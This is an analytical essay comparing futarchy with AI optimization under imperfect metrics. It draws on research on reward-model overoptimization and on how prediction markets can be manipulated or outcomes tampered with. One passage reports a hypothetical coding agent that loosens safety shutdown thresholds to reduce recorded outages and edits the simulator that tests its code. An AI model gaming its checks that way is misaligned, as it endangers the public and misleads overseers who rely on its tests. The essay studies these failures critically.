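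Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a rule that accepts every option above a threshold, which is closer to how a futarchy decides. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to what it would be without selection if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but can rise without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. They also examined two reward models, which are programs that score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a country's laws.

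If the error is independent of the true value, over-selection at worst wastes the effort of choosing. It does real harm only if the two are linked. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst policies have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the true value of the selected policies falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail doesn't guarantee safety once the link exists. The childcare credit has such a link, since it raises GDP by using up time that parents wanted to spend with their own children.

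An invented example shows how few exploits are needed to do damage. It keeps the normal model, but 1 proposal in 200 is an exploit with a score of 6 and a true value of −3.

| Proposals considered | Winner's true value without exploits | Winner's true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.77 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −2.9 |

A list of ten has a 5% chance of containing an exploit, and a list of 1,000 has a 99% chance, so limited search can make the failure much less likely for a single choice. Capping the metric wouldn't have the same effect. It would rule out the infinite errors in the mathematical results, but none of the exploits in this table needed a score above 6.

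### Measuring optimization pressure

Gao and colleagues ran an early experiment on this with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Reward models usually learn from human judgments, but these are expensive, so the team trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one, with 6 billion parameters. They had a language model write many answers to a question and kept the answer that a small reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score for it rose at first and then fell.

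They measured optimization pressure by how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. The unit is the nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. For the best of n random options, the pressure is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to about 1.4 nats for 10 options and 5.9 for 1,000. Because of the logarithm, a list a hundred times as long adds only 4.5 nats.

If d is the square root of the pressure, the large model's score closely followed

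d(α − βd),

where α reflects the early gains and β the losses that eventually overtake them. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the pressure. Suppose that 1,000 options are ideal. To lose the whole gain again, one would have to choose from about 50 billion. Random sampling is a very inefficient way of getting into trouble.

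Later work has mostly supported the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a closely related formula, which Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, to training methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data about people's preferences. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

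√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the pressure. Once K passes log M, pushing harder gains nothing and risks doing harm. So to make twice as much pressure worthwhile, we would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. If anything similar holds for a futarchy, voters would have to tell their representatives vastly more about what they value to justify a modest increase in search.

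Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the most direct argument for limiting search. They consider an optimizer that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Under their conditions, a very capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless its designers provide an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behavior is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity company does two things a clumsy agent could not. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, to reduce the number of recorded outages, and it edits the simulator that is supposed to test its code.

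Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little the designers can communicate, optimizing some imperfect objective by some limited amount improves on the starting point. They call this Goldilocks' law. One of their main assumptions is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. This is a severe assumption, although they relax it by grouping similar outcomes. The law also doesn't specify how much optimization is right, and Maier and colleagues, as we saw, doubt that anyone can locate the turning point in advance. There may also be little warning before it, because *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports cases in which more capable systems suddenly changed their behavior.

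### Proposals that somebody designed

The formula for best-of-n pressure assumes that the options are random draws from a fixed pool, but people write policy proposals with goals in mind. A consulting firm that wants the tenfold refund can read the definition of W, look for the easiest way to raise it, and submit a single bill. With only one option, the formula gives a pressure of zero, yet this bill could be a worse exploit than any of 1,000 randomly drawn ones.

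Gao and colleagues themselves warn that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behavior while barely shifting the distribution of its answers. They also say that the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may break down for systems that can. Economists and lobbyists can manipulate a metric deliberately.

Much of the search also happens before the market opens. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes researchers who try many versions of an experiment, report only the best, and try more versions as the rewards grow and each attempt gets cheaper. A futarchy would create the same incentive. If it costs $100 to draft a version of a bill and estimate its effect on W, a firm could test 1,000 versions for the same amount as Hanson's $100,000 fee and submit only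 the best, so the public would see just that one. AI drafting would lower the cost of each version further.

Counting proposals can also overstate the pressure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact figure can level off below it. If 1,000 submissions are all versions of 20 equally common ideas, picking the best idea exerts at most ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 submissions.

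The size of the price gap might be a better warning sign. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning looked very different for a given number of nats but much more alike for a given score on the small reward model. By analogy, a five-cent gap for rebuilding the ports is unremarkable, but a thirty-cent gap for a minor change in tax law should make people suspicious. Under a futarchy's decision rule, however, a wider gap is an even better reason to adopt the policy.

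A futarchy also adopts every proposal that clears the margin m, and each new proposal starts from the country that the previous ones left behind, much as each step in reinforcement learning builds on the last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, the shift from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, rather than logarithmically. So even if each decision selects from a short list and brings a small improvement, forty years of decisions could take a country far from the conditions in which people trusted the metric.

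The invented exploits illustrate the same point. At a shared rate of five exploits per 1,000 proposals, a country that considers ten proposals a year will come across one exploit every 20 years on average, while a country that considers 1,000 will come across five a year. The first country takes 100 years to find five, which is an advantage only if something useful happens in that time.

### When the metric leaves something out

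*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where this process ends. It assumes that people value several features of the world and always want more of each, but that limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. The metric counts only some of these features. An optimizer changes the world step by step until it has raised the metric as far as it can.

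Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the metric ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could get a higher score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase a measured feature, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is about how much this harms people. It adds the condition that, loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If at least one unmeasured feature can also fall low enough, welfare eventually drops below any given level, for every incomplete metric and every method of optimization.

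We can adapt their example of a content-recommendation system to a country. Suppose people care about income, lifespan, time with family, and trust between neighbors. Welfare is the sum of the four. None can go below 0, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The country starts with income and lifespan at 1 and the other two at 7, for a welfare of 16. W counts only income and lifespan.

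Successive policies now move resources evenly from the unmeasured pair to the measured pair. At first this is good for everyone. Welfare peaks at 20 when all four goods are at 5, by which point W has risen from 2 to 10. But traders can still find ways to raise W, so the policies continue until income and lifespan are at about 7.1 and family time and trust are at zero. W and welfare are then both 14.1, which is the highest possible value for W but a lower level of welfare than the country started with.

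If the metric stays fixed, slow search delays the loss but doesn't reduce it. The proof doesn't depend on speed, so a futarchy that took a hundred years to make these changes would reach the same end as an AI that took a week.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the second theorem is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it rules out any measure of welfare with a worst possible value, although optimization can go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things get. It is too weak because the harm occurs only if the unmeasured features can fall far enough. Neth's example has two goods, happiness and beauty, and a government that maximizes only happiness. A country that starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4, ends with about 4.25 and is slightly better off. One that starts with 3 of each also ends with about 4.25, and loses almost a third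 of its welfare. A crude metric may therefore do less harm, or even some good, in a country where most things are already going badly.

Neth replaces the condition with a simpler one, which requires that some unmeasured feature is not yet at its minimum and that any world where it reached its minimum would be worse than today's. This is quite plausible for many things a metric might omit. For example, it's hard to think of a rise in GDP that would make up for parents never seeing their children. If the condition holds and the process runs to its end, people will be worse off than if they had never started it.

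A real futarchy might stop before the process reaches its end, because the margin m blocks small gains and nobody might propose the last few damaging policies. Constitutional rights can also raise the minimum for features that somebody has thought to protect. If courts protect a parent's right to a certain amount of leave, family time can't fall to zero, however much the market would gain from it. Neth also points out that we can't tell from long-run results how soon the losses begin. A country could turn back before it is too late, but somebody would have to change the metric or stop the process.

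### Updating the metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can prevent the loss by revising the metric, or switching off the optimizer, at fixed intervals. If the optimizer might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmeasured features only as far as needed to raise measured ones.

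At each update, people measure the features they currently care about most relative to the resources those features require. For small enough changes, any gain in this metric is then also a gain in welfare. As the world changes, other features become more important, and people revise the metric again. In the example above, representatives could add family time and trust to W once income and lifespan had caught up with them. They would need to do this when welfare was around 20.

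The condition for success connects speed with the time between updates:

speed of change × time between updates < distance over which the metric remains reliable.

Suppose the metric W is reliable until the country has moved 6 units from where it stood when W was last updated. If representatives revise W every four years, policies that move the country 1 unit a year keep it within that range, because it moves only 4 units between updates. Policies that move it 2 units a year take it 8 units, which is too far. But even at 1 unit a year, the country moves too far if representatives revise W only every ten years, because it moves 10 units between updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express the requirement as the optimizer not changing the world too quickly for people to respond.

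Experience with AI suggests that updating helps, within limits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that when developers repeatedly collect new judgments and retrain the reward model, over-optimization shrinks from round to round. The improvements began to level off after three rounds, however, and the problem never disappeared. Gao and colleagues had earlier estimated that splitting a given amount of optimization into k rounds adds a benefit proportional to ln k, so four rounds would help twice as much as two, and sixteen twice as much as four. By their account, updating does not reduce regressional Goodhart, the disappointment that comes from selecting options partly for lucky errors in their scores.

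Neth doubts that people could carry out the ideal version of this plan. They would have to measure every feature the metric might need and know how much each currently matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest alternative, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best metric available, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. This seems well suited to public policy, because people often sense that life is getting worse before they can say by how much. It won't find the best possible world, and the first step might already be a mistake, but it can stop a long decline if people recognize the decline and are able to stop the policies behind it.

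### Slowness and the correction lag

The effect of this reaction time on the total damage is easiest to see in a simple model, with numbers invented for illustration.

Suppose a futarchy adopts two exploits a year. Nine-tenths of them are reversible, and people reverse each of these after a correction lag of three years. The remaining tenth do permanent harm. After t years, for any t above three, the number of exploits still doing harm is

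r(1 − p)L + rpt,

where r is the number adopted each year, p is the irreversible share and L is the correction lag.

After the first three years, about 2 × 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 reversible exploits are in force at any time, because people repeal old ones as fast as the markets approve new ones. If each does one unit of harm a year, the yearly loss from reversible exploits is bounded at about 5.4 units. The number of irreversible exploits grows by 0.2 a year, reaching 5.4 after 27 years and 6 after 30, and it keeps growing after that.

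If the futarchy runs at half the speed, adopting one exploit a year, the reversible part of the damage falls to 2.7. The irreversible part still reaches 6, but after 60 years instead of 30. However, if the futarchy is slower because it considers half as many proposals, it also adopts half as many good policies, so the damage per good policy hasn't changed.

The improvement could also disappear, because an institution that is slow to adopt policies may be just as slow to repeal them. If adoption halves but the correction lag doubles to six years, the reversible part is 1 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the same as before.

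Slow search reduces the damage more when people learn from each exploit. Suppose people learn from the childcare credit that W ignores unpaid work, and representatives fix this when they repeal the credit, three years after it passed. Until then, other firms can exploit the same gap with tax credits for paid cooking, cleaning and care of elderly parents. At two exploits a year, about six more get through before the fix, while at one every four years, usually none does. Much as in the result on updating the metric, the important quantity is the rate of adoption multiplied by the correction lag. If it is well below one, people can usually correct one mistake before the next arrives.

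Defenders of futarchy have a good case that its slow search makes it safer than the AI in Kaufman's comparison. An AI that carried out two exploits a day, with the same three-year lag and the same irreversible share, would have nearly 2,000 reversible exploits in force at once. It would also cause as much permanent harm in a month as the futarchy causes in 30 years. If people could correct the AI's exploits no faster than the futarchy's, they would never catch up. They have a much better chance of keeping up with the futarchy. But slow search helps only if it is slow relative to the lag, and a country that uses the extra time badly will suffer most of the same damage later.

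The irreversible share may depend on the lag. Three years after the credit passes, thousands of childcare firms may have signed leases, parents may have taken jobs that they can't easily leave, and the industry may have hired lobbyists. Suppose that 5% of the reversible exploits in force become permanent each year. That adds about 0.25 permanent exploits a year to the original 0.2, so permanent harm builds up more than twice as fast. Shortening the lag then reduces both the time that reversible exploits do harm and the number that become permanent, while slower adoption still only postpones the permanent harm.

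### Harms that slowness hides

A slow decline is also harder to notice. If the time parents spend with their children fell by 14% overnight, it would be major news. If it fell by 0.5% a year, the same loss would take about 30 years, and little would seem to change in any single year. By the end, many voters would be too young to remember the earlier level. For this kind of harm, a slower futarchy may have a longer correction lag, because people take longer to notice the problem.

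Some policies do harm that goes unnoticed for years. A farming policy could raise output for 20 years while it depletes the groundwater. A school policy could improve test scores for a decade but leave students with little interest in reading. Neth notes that effects on welfare can lag behind the optimization that causes them, which undermines a plan to stop when things get worse. By the time the wells run dry, the government may have adopted hundreds of further policies on the assumption that the farming policy was a success.

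It can also be difficult to tell which policy is responsible. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile outsiders as other possible reasons for a fall in welfare. The effect of a policy that works quickly is fairly clear, since people can compare the month before with the month after. A policy that works over 20 years overlaps with recessions, new technology and several changes of government. Voters may agree that trust between neighbors has declined and still repeal the wrong law. If nobody ever traces a harm to its source, the exploit is effectively irreversible, even if it would be easy to repeal.

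Finally, the discount rate can hide slow harms even when W measures them perfectly. With δ at 0.97, a unit of welfare 60 years from now counts for only about 0.16 today. A policy might add 1 unit a year for the next ten years and then, starting in year 60, reduce welfare by 4 units a year for ten years. The gain would add about 8.5 to W and the loss would subtract about 5.6, so traders who forecast correctly should approve the policy, even though people alive in 60 years would lose four times as much as people today would gain.

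## Does having many competing traders help?

A futarchy has thousands of traders who can profit from each other's mistakes, whereas the misdirected AI in Kaufman's comparison has nobody to contradict it. Competition improves forecasts of the welfare measure W, but traders have little reason to correct any other kind of mistake.

### What competition corrects

Hanson cites research on election betting in which traders as a group had ordinary biases. They expected the candidate they favored to win, and thought he had won the debates. But the traders whose offers others accepted were much less biased. They invested twice as much as the rest and made a sixth as many errors. Betting markets also beat major national polls for US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons.

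Suppose each trader in a futarchy estimates how much a proposal would change W, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. The price gap equals the average estimate, and a proposal passes if the gap is above 0.02. With one trader, 34% of proposals with no effect on W would pass by chance. With 100 traders whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error falls to 0.005, and almost none of these proposals pass. The errors may not be independent if the traders all rely on similar AI models.

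An exploit that raises W by 0.03 would pass 58% of the time with a single trader and 98% of the time with the 100 traders. Averaging removes the errors that differ from trader to trader, but it doesn't remove the difference between W and welfare, which is the same for everyone because every contract pays out on W. Better forecasting therefore makes the exploit more likely to pass.

Suppose Maria knows that the childcare credit is harmful. Contracts on W given the credit trade at $0.56, and status quo contracts trade at $0.55. Maria expects the credit to bring W to 0.58. If she buys 1,000 contracts on the credit, she helps it pass and expects to make $20 if it does. If she stays out of the market, someone else makes the $20. If she sells 1,000 contracts to hold the price down and the credit passes, she expects to lose $20. Traders who share her forecast will also buy from her until the price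 reaches $0.58.

Trying to persuade the other traders instead wouldn't help, because even a perfect argument that the credit makes families miserable gives them no reason to change their estimate of W. She can make money from her knowledge only if she expects representatives to agree with her soon, because she could then bet in the veto market on next year's definition of welfare. Otherwise, she alone would bear the cost of defending time with children, while every family in the country would benefit.

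Competition also changes who has the money to trade. Suppose traders who refuse to profit from exploits start with half the money and earn 3% a year, while the other traders earn 8%. After 30 years, the first group holds 19% of the money. Hanson remarks that rich people who throw their money away don't stay rich for long. He means this as reassurance about foolish traders, but it also applies to traders who give up profits on principle.

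### Can a rich trader move the price?

If prices decide policy, a construction company that wants to rebuild the ports has a reason to buy contracts on the port plan, whatever it thinks of the plan. Defenders of decision markets have a good answer to this.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be near some target that the others don't know exactly. In this model, the average target has no effect on prices. To see why, suppose traders expect the company to buy about 10,000 contracts. If they see 10,000 purchases, they learn nothing about ports and leave the price alone. If they see 13,000, they can't tell whether the company was unusually eager or somebody has good news, so they let the price rise a little. If they see 7,000, they let it fall. So the company adds noise to the price but can't, on average,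 push it in the direction it wants.

The noise can even be useful. Somebody who has studied ports can make money from the company's uninformed trades, so more people find it worthwhile to study ports. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concludes that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for a betting market on climate change.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 laboratory experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether traders could manipulate a market's price. An asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out its value. Some traders also received a bonus based on the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders took this into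 account, and the manipulation failed.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to guess an asset's value, either 0 or 100, by watching the market. Each trader had a hint that was right two-thirds of the time. Manipulators earned a bonus that depended on how many outsiders guessed a target value unrelated to the true one. They tried to move prices, but the outsiders' guesses were no less accurate. Attempts at manipulation outside the laboratory have mostly failed too. Candidates have bet on themselves and gamblers have placed large bets at racetracks, but these bets usually moved the price only briefly, if at all.

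In these experiments, however, the manipulators lost money on their own bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint. Their manipulator knew the asset's true value, held a third of all the cash in the market, and kept none of the trading profits. He earned money, up to $12.50 a round, only when outsiders invested in the wrong outcome.

To judge the prices, they calculated the best estimate possible from all eight traders' hints. If three hints pointed to 100 and five to 0, for example, the best estimate was 20. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate was 0.69. When the ordinary traders had extra cash, it was 0.59, so more money in the market did little harm by itself. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02, so the prices were useless as estimates.

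Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type and designed the experiment to favor the manipulator, so their results show that manipulation can work but not how often it would. They also found that the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative when the prices of completed trades did not. A futarchy could use these offers too, but manipulators would then have a reason to place misleading ones.

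How far the reassuring results apply thus depends on who has the money. Hanson argues that even Bill Gates, then the richest person alive, had little wealth compared with all speculators together. This is a fair point about a widely watched national market. But few speculators would study a proposal about dredging rules, and a single shipping company might well hold a third of the money in that market. The DAOs that use decision markets today are even more exposed, since the $50.5 million that Galaxy counted averages only about $2.3 million per DAO.

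One remedy, which Hanson mentions, is to limit how much each person can bet. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, goes further and recommends giving everyone the same amount of play money, so that people gain influence only by being right repeatedly. He reports that on four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, his own play-money market, Hypermind, was about 16% more accurate than PredictIt, which strictly capped bets, and 17% more accurate than Betfair, which didn't. Four events are a small sample, and he makes his living from such markets. More importantly, nobody could win a port contract by manipulating Hypermind's prices. If those prices decided who got the contract, a company would gladly lose all its play money to win it.

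### Traders who change the outcome

A trader who can't move the price may still be able to influence the outcome people are betting on. Demski points out that betting markets reward this most when the event is unlikely. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a disaster costs $0.01, a trader who can cause the disaster makes a profit of 99 times the stake, while a trader who can prevent it has to buy the other side at $0.99 and makes a profit of about 1%.

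Demski suggests changing the stakes to even this out. For instance, the buyer of the $0.01 contract could have to deposit another $0.98, refundable whatever happened. If he won, he would then make $0.99 on a stake of $0.99. With matching credit for the other side, the bodyguard would double his money too. But the deposit also discourages honest people who have noticed that a disaster is more likely than others think.

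Contracts on national welfare don't offer such long odds. Suppose a saboteur can damage an entire country enough to bring W down from 0.55 to 0.45. He sells contracts at $0.55, puts up $0.45 for each to cover the largest possible payout, and makes $0.10 on each, a return of 22%.

Hanson thinks such sabotage is rare. Anyone who can damage a company could already profit by betting against its shares, yet the closest case he could find was Roger Duronio's. In 2002, Duronio set off a destructive program on 1,000 computers at his employer, PaineWebber, after spending $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price fell. He did $3 million of damage, but the price didn't fall, and he was soon caught.

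Hanson adds that biasing a decision is harder than profiting from damage. If a saboteur will reduce W by 0.05 whether or not the port plan passes, both prices fall by the same amount and the decision doesn't change. To block the plan, he has to commit to doing the damage only if it passes. He must also have enough money to move the price himself, or convince rich traders that he means it without alerting the police. Hanson says much the same about people who might corrupt the statistics.

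Two cases from 2026, both on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, show how this works when the outcome is easier to change. One market, on the daily high temperature in Paris, took its data from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature there was falling on the evening of April 15 when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Something similar had happened on April 6. People bet about $1.4 million on the two days, with more than double the usual volume on each. One trader made over $21,000 by betting that the high on April 15 would not be 18°C.

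France's weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about tampering. In a statement to DL News, it cited both the data and physical findings on one of its instruments. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, though investigators had not confirmed the cause.

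The other case began when Emanuel Fabian reported for *The Times of Israel* that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh on March 10. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and a missile that Israel intercepted would not count. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that strangers began asking him to write that only fragments had fallen. Someone circulated a fake email in which he agreed. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and described his family.

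Fabian went to the police and didn't change his report, although he told an interviewer he had at least considered changing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian worries that other journalists may give in if someone promises them part of the winnings.

Neither case disproves Hanson's argument about biasing decisions, since the bettors apparently wanted only to win their bets. But both weaken his reassurance that people rarely do harm to win. National welfare is harder to change than a thermometer reading or a 150-word news item, but a futarchy would also use narrower measures. For decisions too small to affect national welfare, Hanson suggests lower-level markets based on measures such as a stadium's profits or the welfare of one region. A person with a grudge or a large bet could tamper with some of these quite easily.

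Having many traders makes tampering more likely. If 1,000 people are about to lose money and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of threatening the person who reports the result, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The traders on the winning side have a reason to protect the result, but they may not hear about the threat in time.

Hanson's proposal to use the median of several agencies would help, because with three weather stations a cheat would have to heat two. Polymarket made a simpler change on April 19, switching to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. This was also late, because the enthusiasts had reported the first spike on the evening it happened, nine days before the second. The harm can also be out of proportion to the winnings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the April 15 readings, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the original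 station's data for takeoffs and landings.

### When adoption is itself news

Even if W measured welfare perfectly and nobody tampered with it, a futarchy could still choose badly, in ways we wouldn't expect from the comparison with AI.

In the two-coin example, information from outside the market made the price of coin B too high, and Hanson proposed fixing this by basing the decision directly on prices at a known moment. In *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Rasmont argues that this is not enough, because traders can create the same problem through their beliefs about each other.

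Rasmont imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But a market would approve such a thing only if traders were confident about the economy, so its approval is a sign of good times. A contract on W given approval pays out only in those times. The gap between the two prices is

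(W in good times − W in bad times) × [P(good | approved) − P(good | rejected)] + effect of the policy.

Suppose W is 0.75 in good times and 0.25 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue reduces W by 0.02. Traders believe that the market approves such monuments 60% of the time in good times and 40% in bad times. The chance of good times is then 60% given approval and 40% given rejection. Expected W is therefore higher given approval by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the market easily approves the statue.

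A trader who knows that the statue is wasteful can't profit by correcting the price. If she ignores what approval reveals, she will sell contracts that pay out mostly in good times and buy contracts that pay out mostly in bad times, and lose money on both. The belief that approval signals good times doesn't need any basis in fact. If traders thought instead that only desperate countries build bronze bulls, they would take approval as a bad sign and the price would be lower. A stimulus program that would help the economy could likewise be rejected because traders take its approval as a sign that a crisis is near.

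Rasmont argues that such beliefs last because informed traders find them convenient. Suppose a trader learns that a recession is coming. If approval has nothing to do with the economy, she has to bet in both the approval market and the rejection market, and the exchange will cancel half her bets. If everyone believes the market rejects bronze bulls in bad times, she can put all her money in the rejection market.

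The bias is greatest when traders are unsure about the economy. If they were already 95% confident of good times, the signal in the example would be worth just under 0.02, too little to offset the harm, so the statue would fail. Rasmont therefore expects the worst results from a large crowd in which everyone knows a little, even though that is also where a market should be most useful.

Hanson's remedy probably deserves more credit than Rasmont gives it. If prices at the moment of decision already reflect everything traders know about the economy, traders learn nothing new from the decision. An unconditional market in W could help get that information into prices. But the remedy is in tension with another part of Hanson's design. He wants the period in which a proposal can pass to be short, so that traders needn't worry about what they may learn later, but he also wants the price gap to last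 two weeks, so that it is clear. In the first week, a trader still has to consider what approval in the second would reveal. And because the exchange cancels all bets on the rejected option, nobody loses money by betting on a groundless belief about it.

Another possible remedy is to make some decisions at random. Rasmont calculates that if a coin flip settles a share ε of decisions, the link between approval and the economy shrinks only to 1 − ε of its original strength, so randomizing 5% of decisions would leave 95% of the link. Stopping the statue would require randomizing at least 60% of them.

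One could also cancel every bet except in the few cases that a coin flip decides, and use the prices merely as advice. The prices should then show what a policy causes, because a coin flip reveals nothing about the economy. Rasmont replies that this makes influence very cheap. Suppose bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise choose the option with the higher price 80% of the time. A company called Pork, Inc. competes for a government contract worth B to it, and bids up its own price with an amount L that it will lose if its bets count. Half of the coin flips go its way, so its expected gain is

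0.99 × 0.8 × B − 0.01 × L/2.

This is positive as long as L is less than about 158 times B. For a contract worth $10 million, the company could stake almost $1.6 billion. An honest trader would have to tie up as much money to oppose it, for a 0.5% chance that her bet counts.

A reader of the essay proposed that a company sell the honest trader tickets that pay $1 only if the coin flip makes her bet count. Each ticket should cost about half a cent. She could use the tickets as security for her bet instead of tying up the full amount. If this works, honest traders could correct much smaller errors, though nobody has tried it on a real decision.

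Rasmont's best evidence from real organizations is weak. In the mid-2000s, the carmaker Ford ran internal markets on how much interest new features would attract if market researchers tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied these markets, reported an optimism bias in the prices of low- and middle-priced features. Rasmont suspects that employees took a decision to test a feature, even one as odd as a built-in vacuum cleaner, as a sign that it had merit. But Ford changed the rules partway through, and employees might overrate their company's ideas for other reasons. Rasmont also allows that a cryptocurrency project may be an exception. If its goal is a high token price, and a bronze bull makes buyers more confident, building the bull serves that goal.

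### Manipulation with a refund

A commenter on Demski's post noticed that called-off bets let a rich trader stop a policy from being tried. He bets that the policy will turn out badly, which drives the price down. The policy is then rejected, so his bets are called off and he gets his money back.

Suppose the port plan would bring W to 0.62, against 0.55 for the status quo. The owner of a rival port offers to sell as many contracts on the plan as anyone wants at $0.56. The traders who know the contracts are worth $0.62 have $10 million between them, enough to buy about 17.9 million. The owner has to put up $0.44 for each, or $7.9 million. If the plan passed, he would lose about $1.07 million. But the price never rises above $0.56, so the gap stays at one cent and the plan fails. Tying up his money for two weeks costs him about $15,000 at 5% annual interest, and he can do the same thing the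 next time somebody proposes the plan.

This undermines the usual defense against manipulators, which is that they lose money to better-informed traders. Here the informed traders, like the manipulators, only get a refund. In this example, a trader who thinks the plan has less than about a 2% chance of passing would do better to leave her money in the bank.

A related worry is that nobody is rewarded for supporting unpopular proposals. Hanson replies that there is always some chance others will join in before the deadline, that supporters could first get the policy tried on a smaller scale, and that every political system has a similar problem. These replies have some force when a proposal is merely unpopular, but a rich opponent can also move his money to the market for the smaller trial.

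Other commenters suggested changing the rules. The government could try any policy whose supporters would bet on it at bold enough odds. It could also let people put money behind policies directly, choose a policy at random with probability proportional to the money behind it, and fine its backers if it did badly. This would make obstruction expensive, but investing would be risky even for someone who knew exactly what each policy would do.

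A rich trader can also use refunds to push a policy through. He sells contracts on the status quo until their price is low enough for the policy to pass, and the exchange then cancels those sales. If he bought contracts on the policy instead, he would lose money if he overpaid. Hanson's proposal to reject 5% of successful changes at random would make selling riskier, because the sales would count one time in 20. It would not affect the owner of the rival port, because the policy he targets never passes. To put the owner's money at risk, the government would have to adopt some rejected policies at random, which Hanson has said could be very expensive.

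This gives Maria a way to defend time with children after all. If she were rich enough, she could block the childcare credit and lose only the interest on her money. But the childcare companies could sell contracts on the status quo at the same time, and the outcome would depend on which side could tie up more money for two weeks.

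## Does public trading reveal a failure in time?

Kaufman's commenters contrasted a futarchy, where everyone can see the proposals and the prices, with a black-box AI. Publicity can shorten the correction lag and lower the total damage by helping people notice an exploit sooner, but only if the harm shows up in something public. The formula for W, the text of each proposal and the prices are public, but traders' reasons mostly aren't, and neither are a policy's effects on things that nobody measures.

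### Same prices, same statistics

Before Maria traded, contracts on the port plan stood at $0.58, against $0.55 for the status quo. Suppose traders also price the childcare credit at $0.58, and the agencies publish a W of 0.58 whichever of the two policies the country adopts. The port plan makes people better off and the credit makes them worse off, but the two look equally promising to anyone watching the prices, and an auditor who checks the market's accuracy finds a perfect forecast in either case.

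Detailed national accounts would help a little, because someone who sees $40 billion of new spending on childcare and no more children than before may start asking questions. But even the full accounts can't show whether the credit does harm. To find that out, someone has to ask the parents. Ana and Ben wanted to be at home with their own children. Suppose that in another country Carla and Dev are also at home, but are lonely and would much rather have a job and colleagues, and the credit leads them to make the same swap. If the two countries are otherwise alike, their accounts and prices are identical, even though the credit is an exploit in the first country and a good policy in the second.

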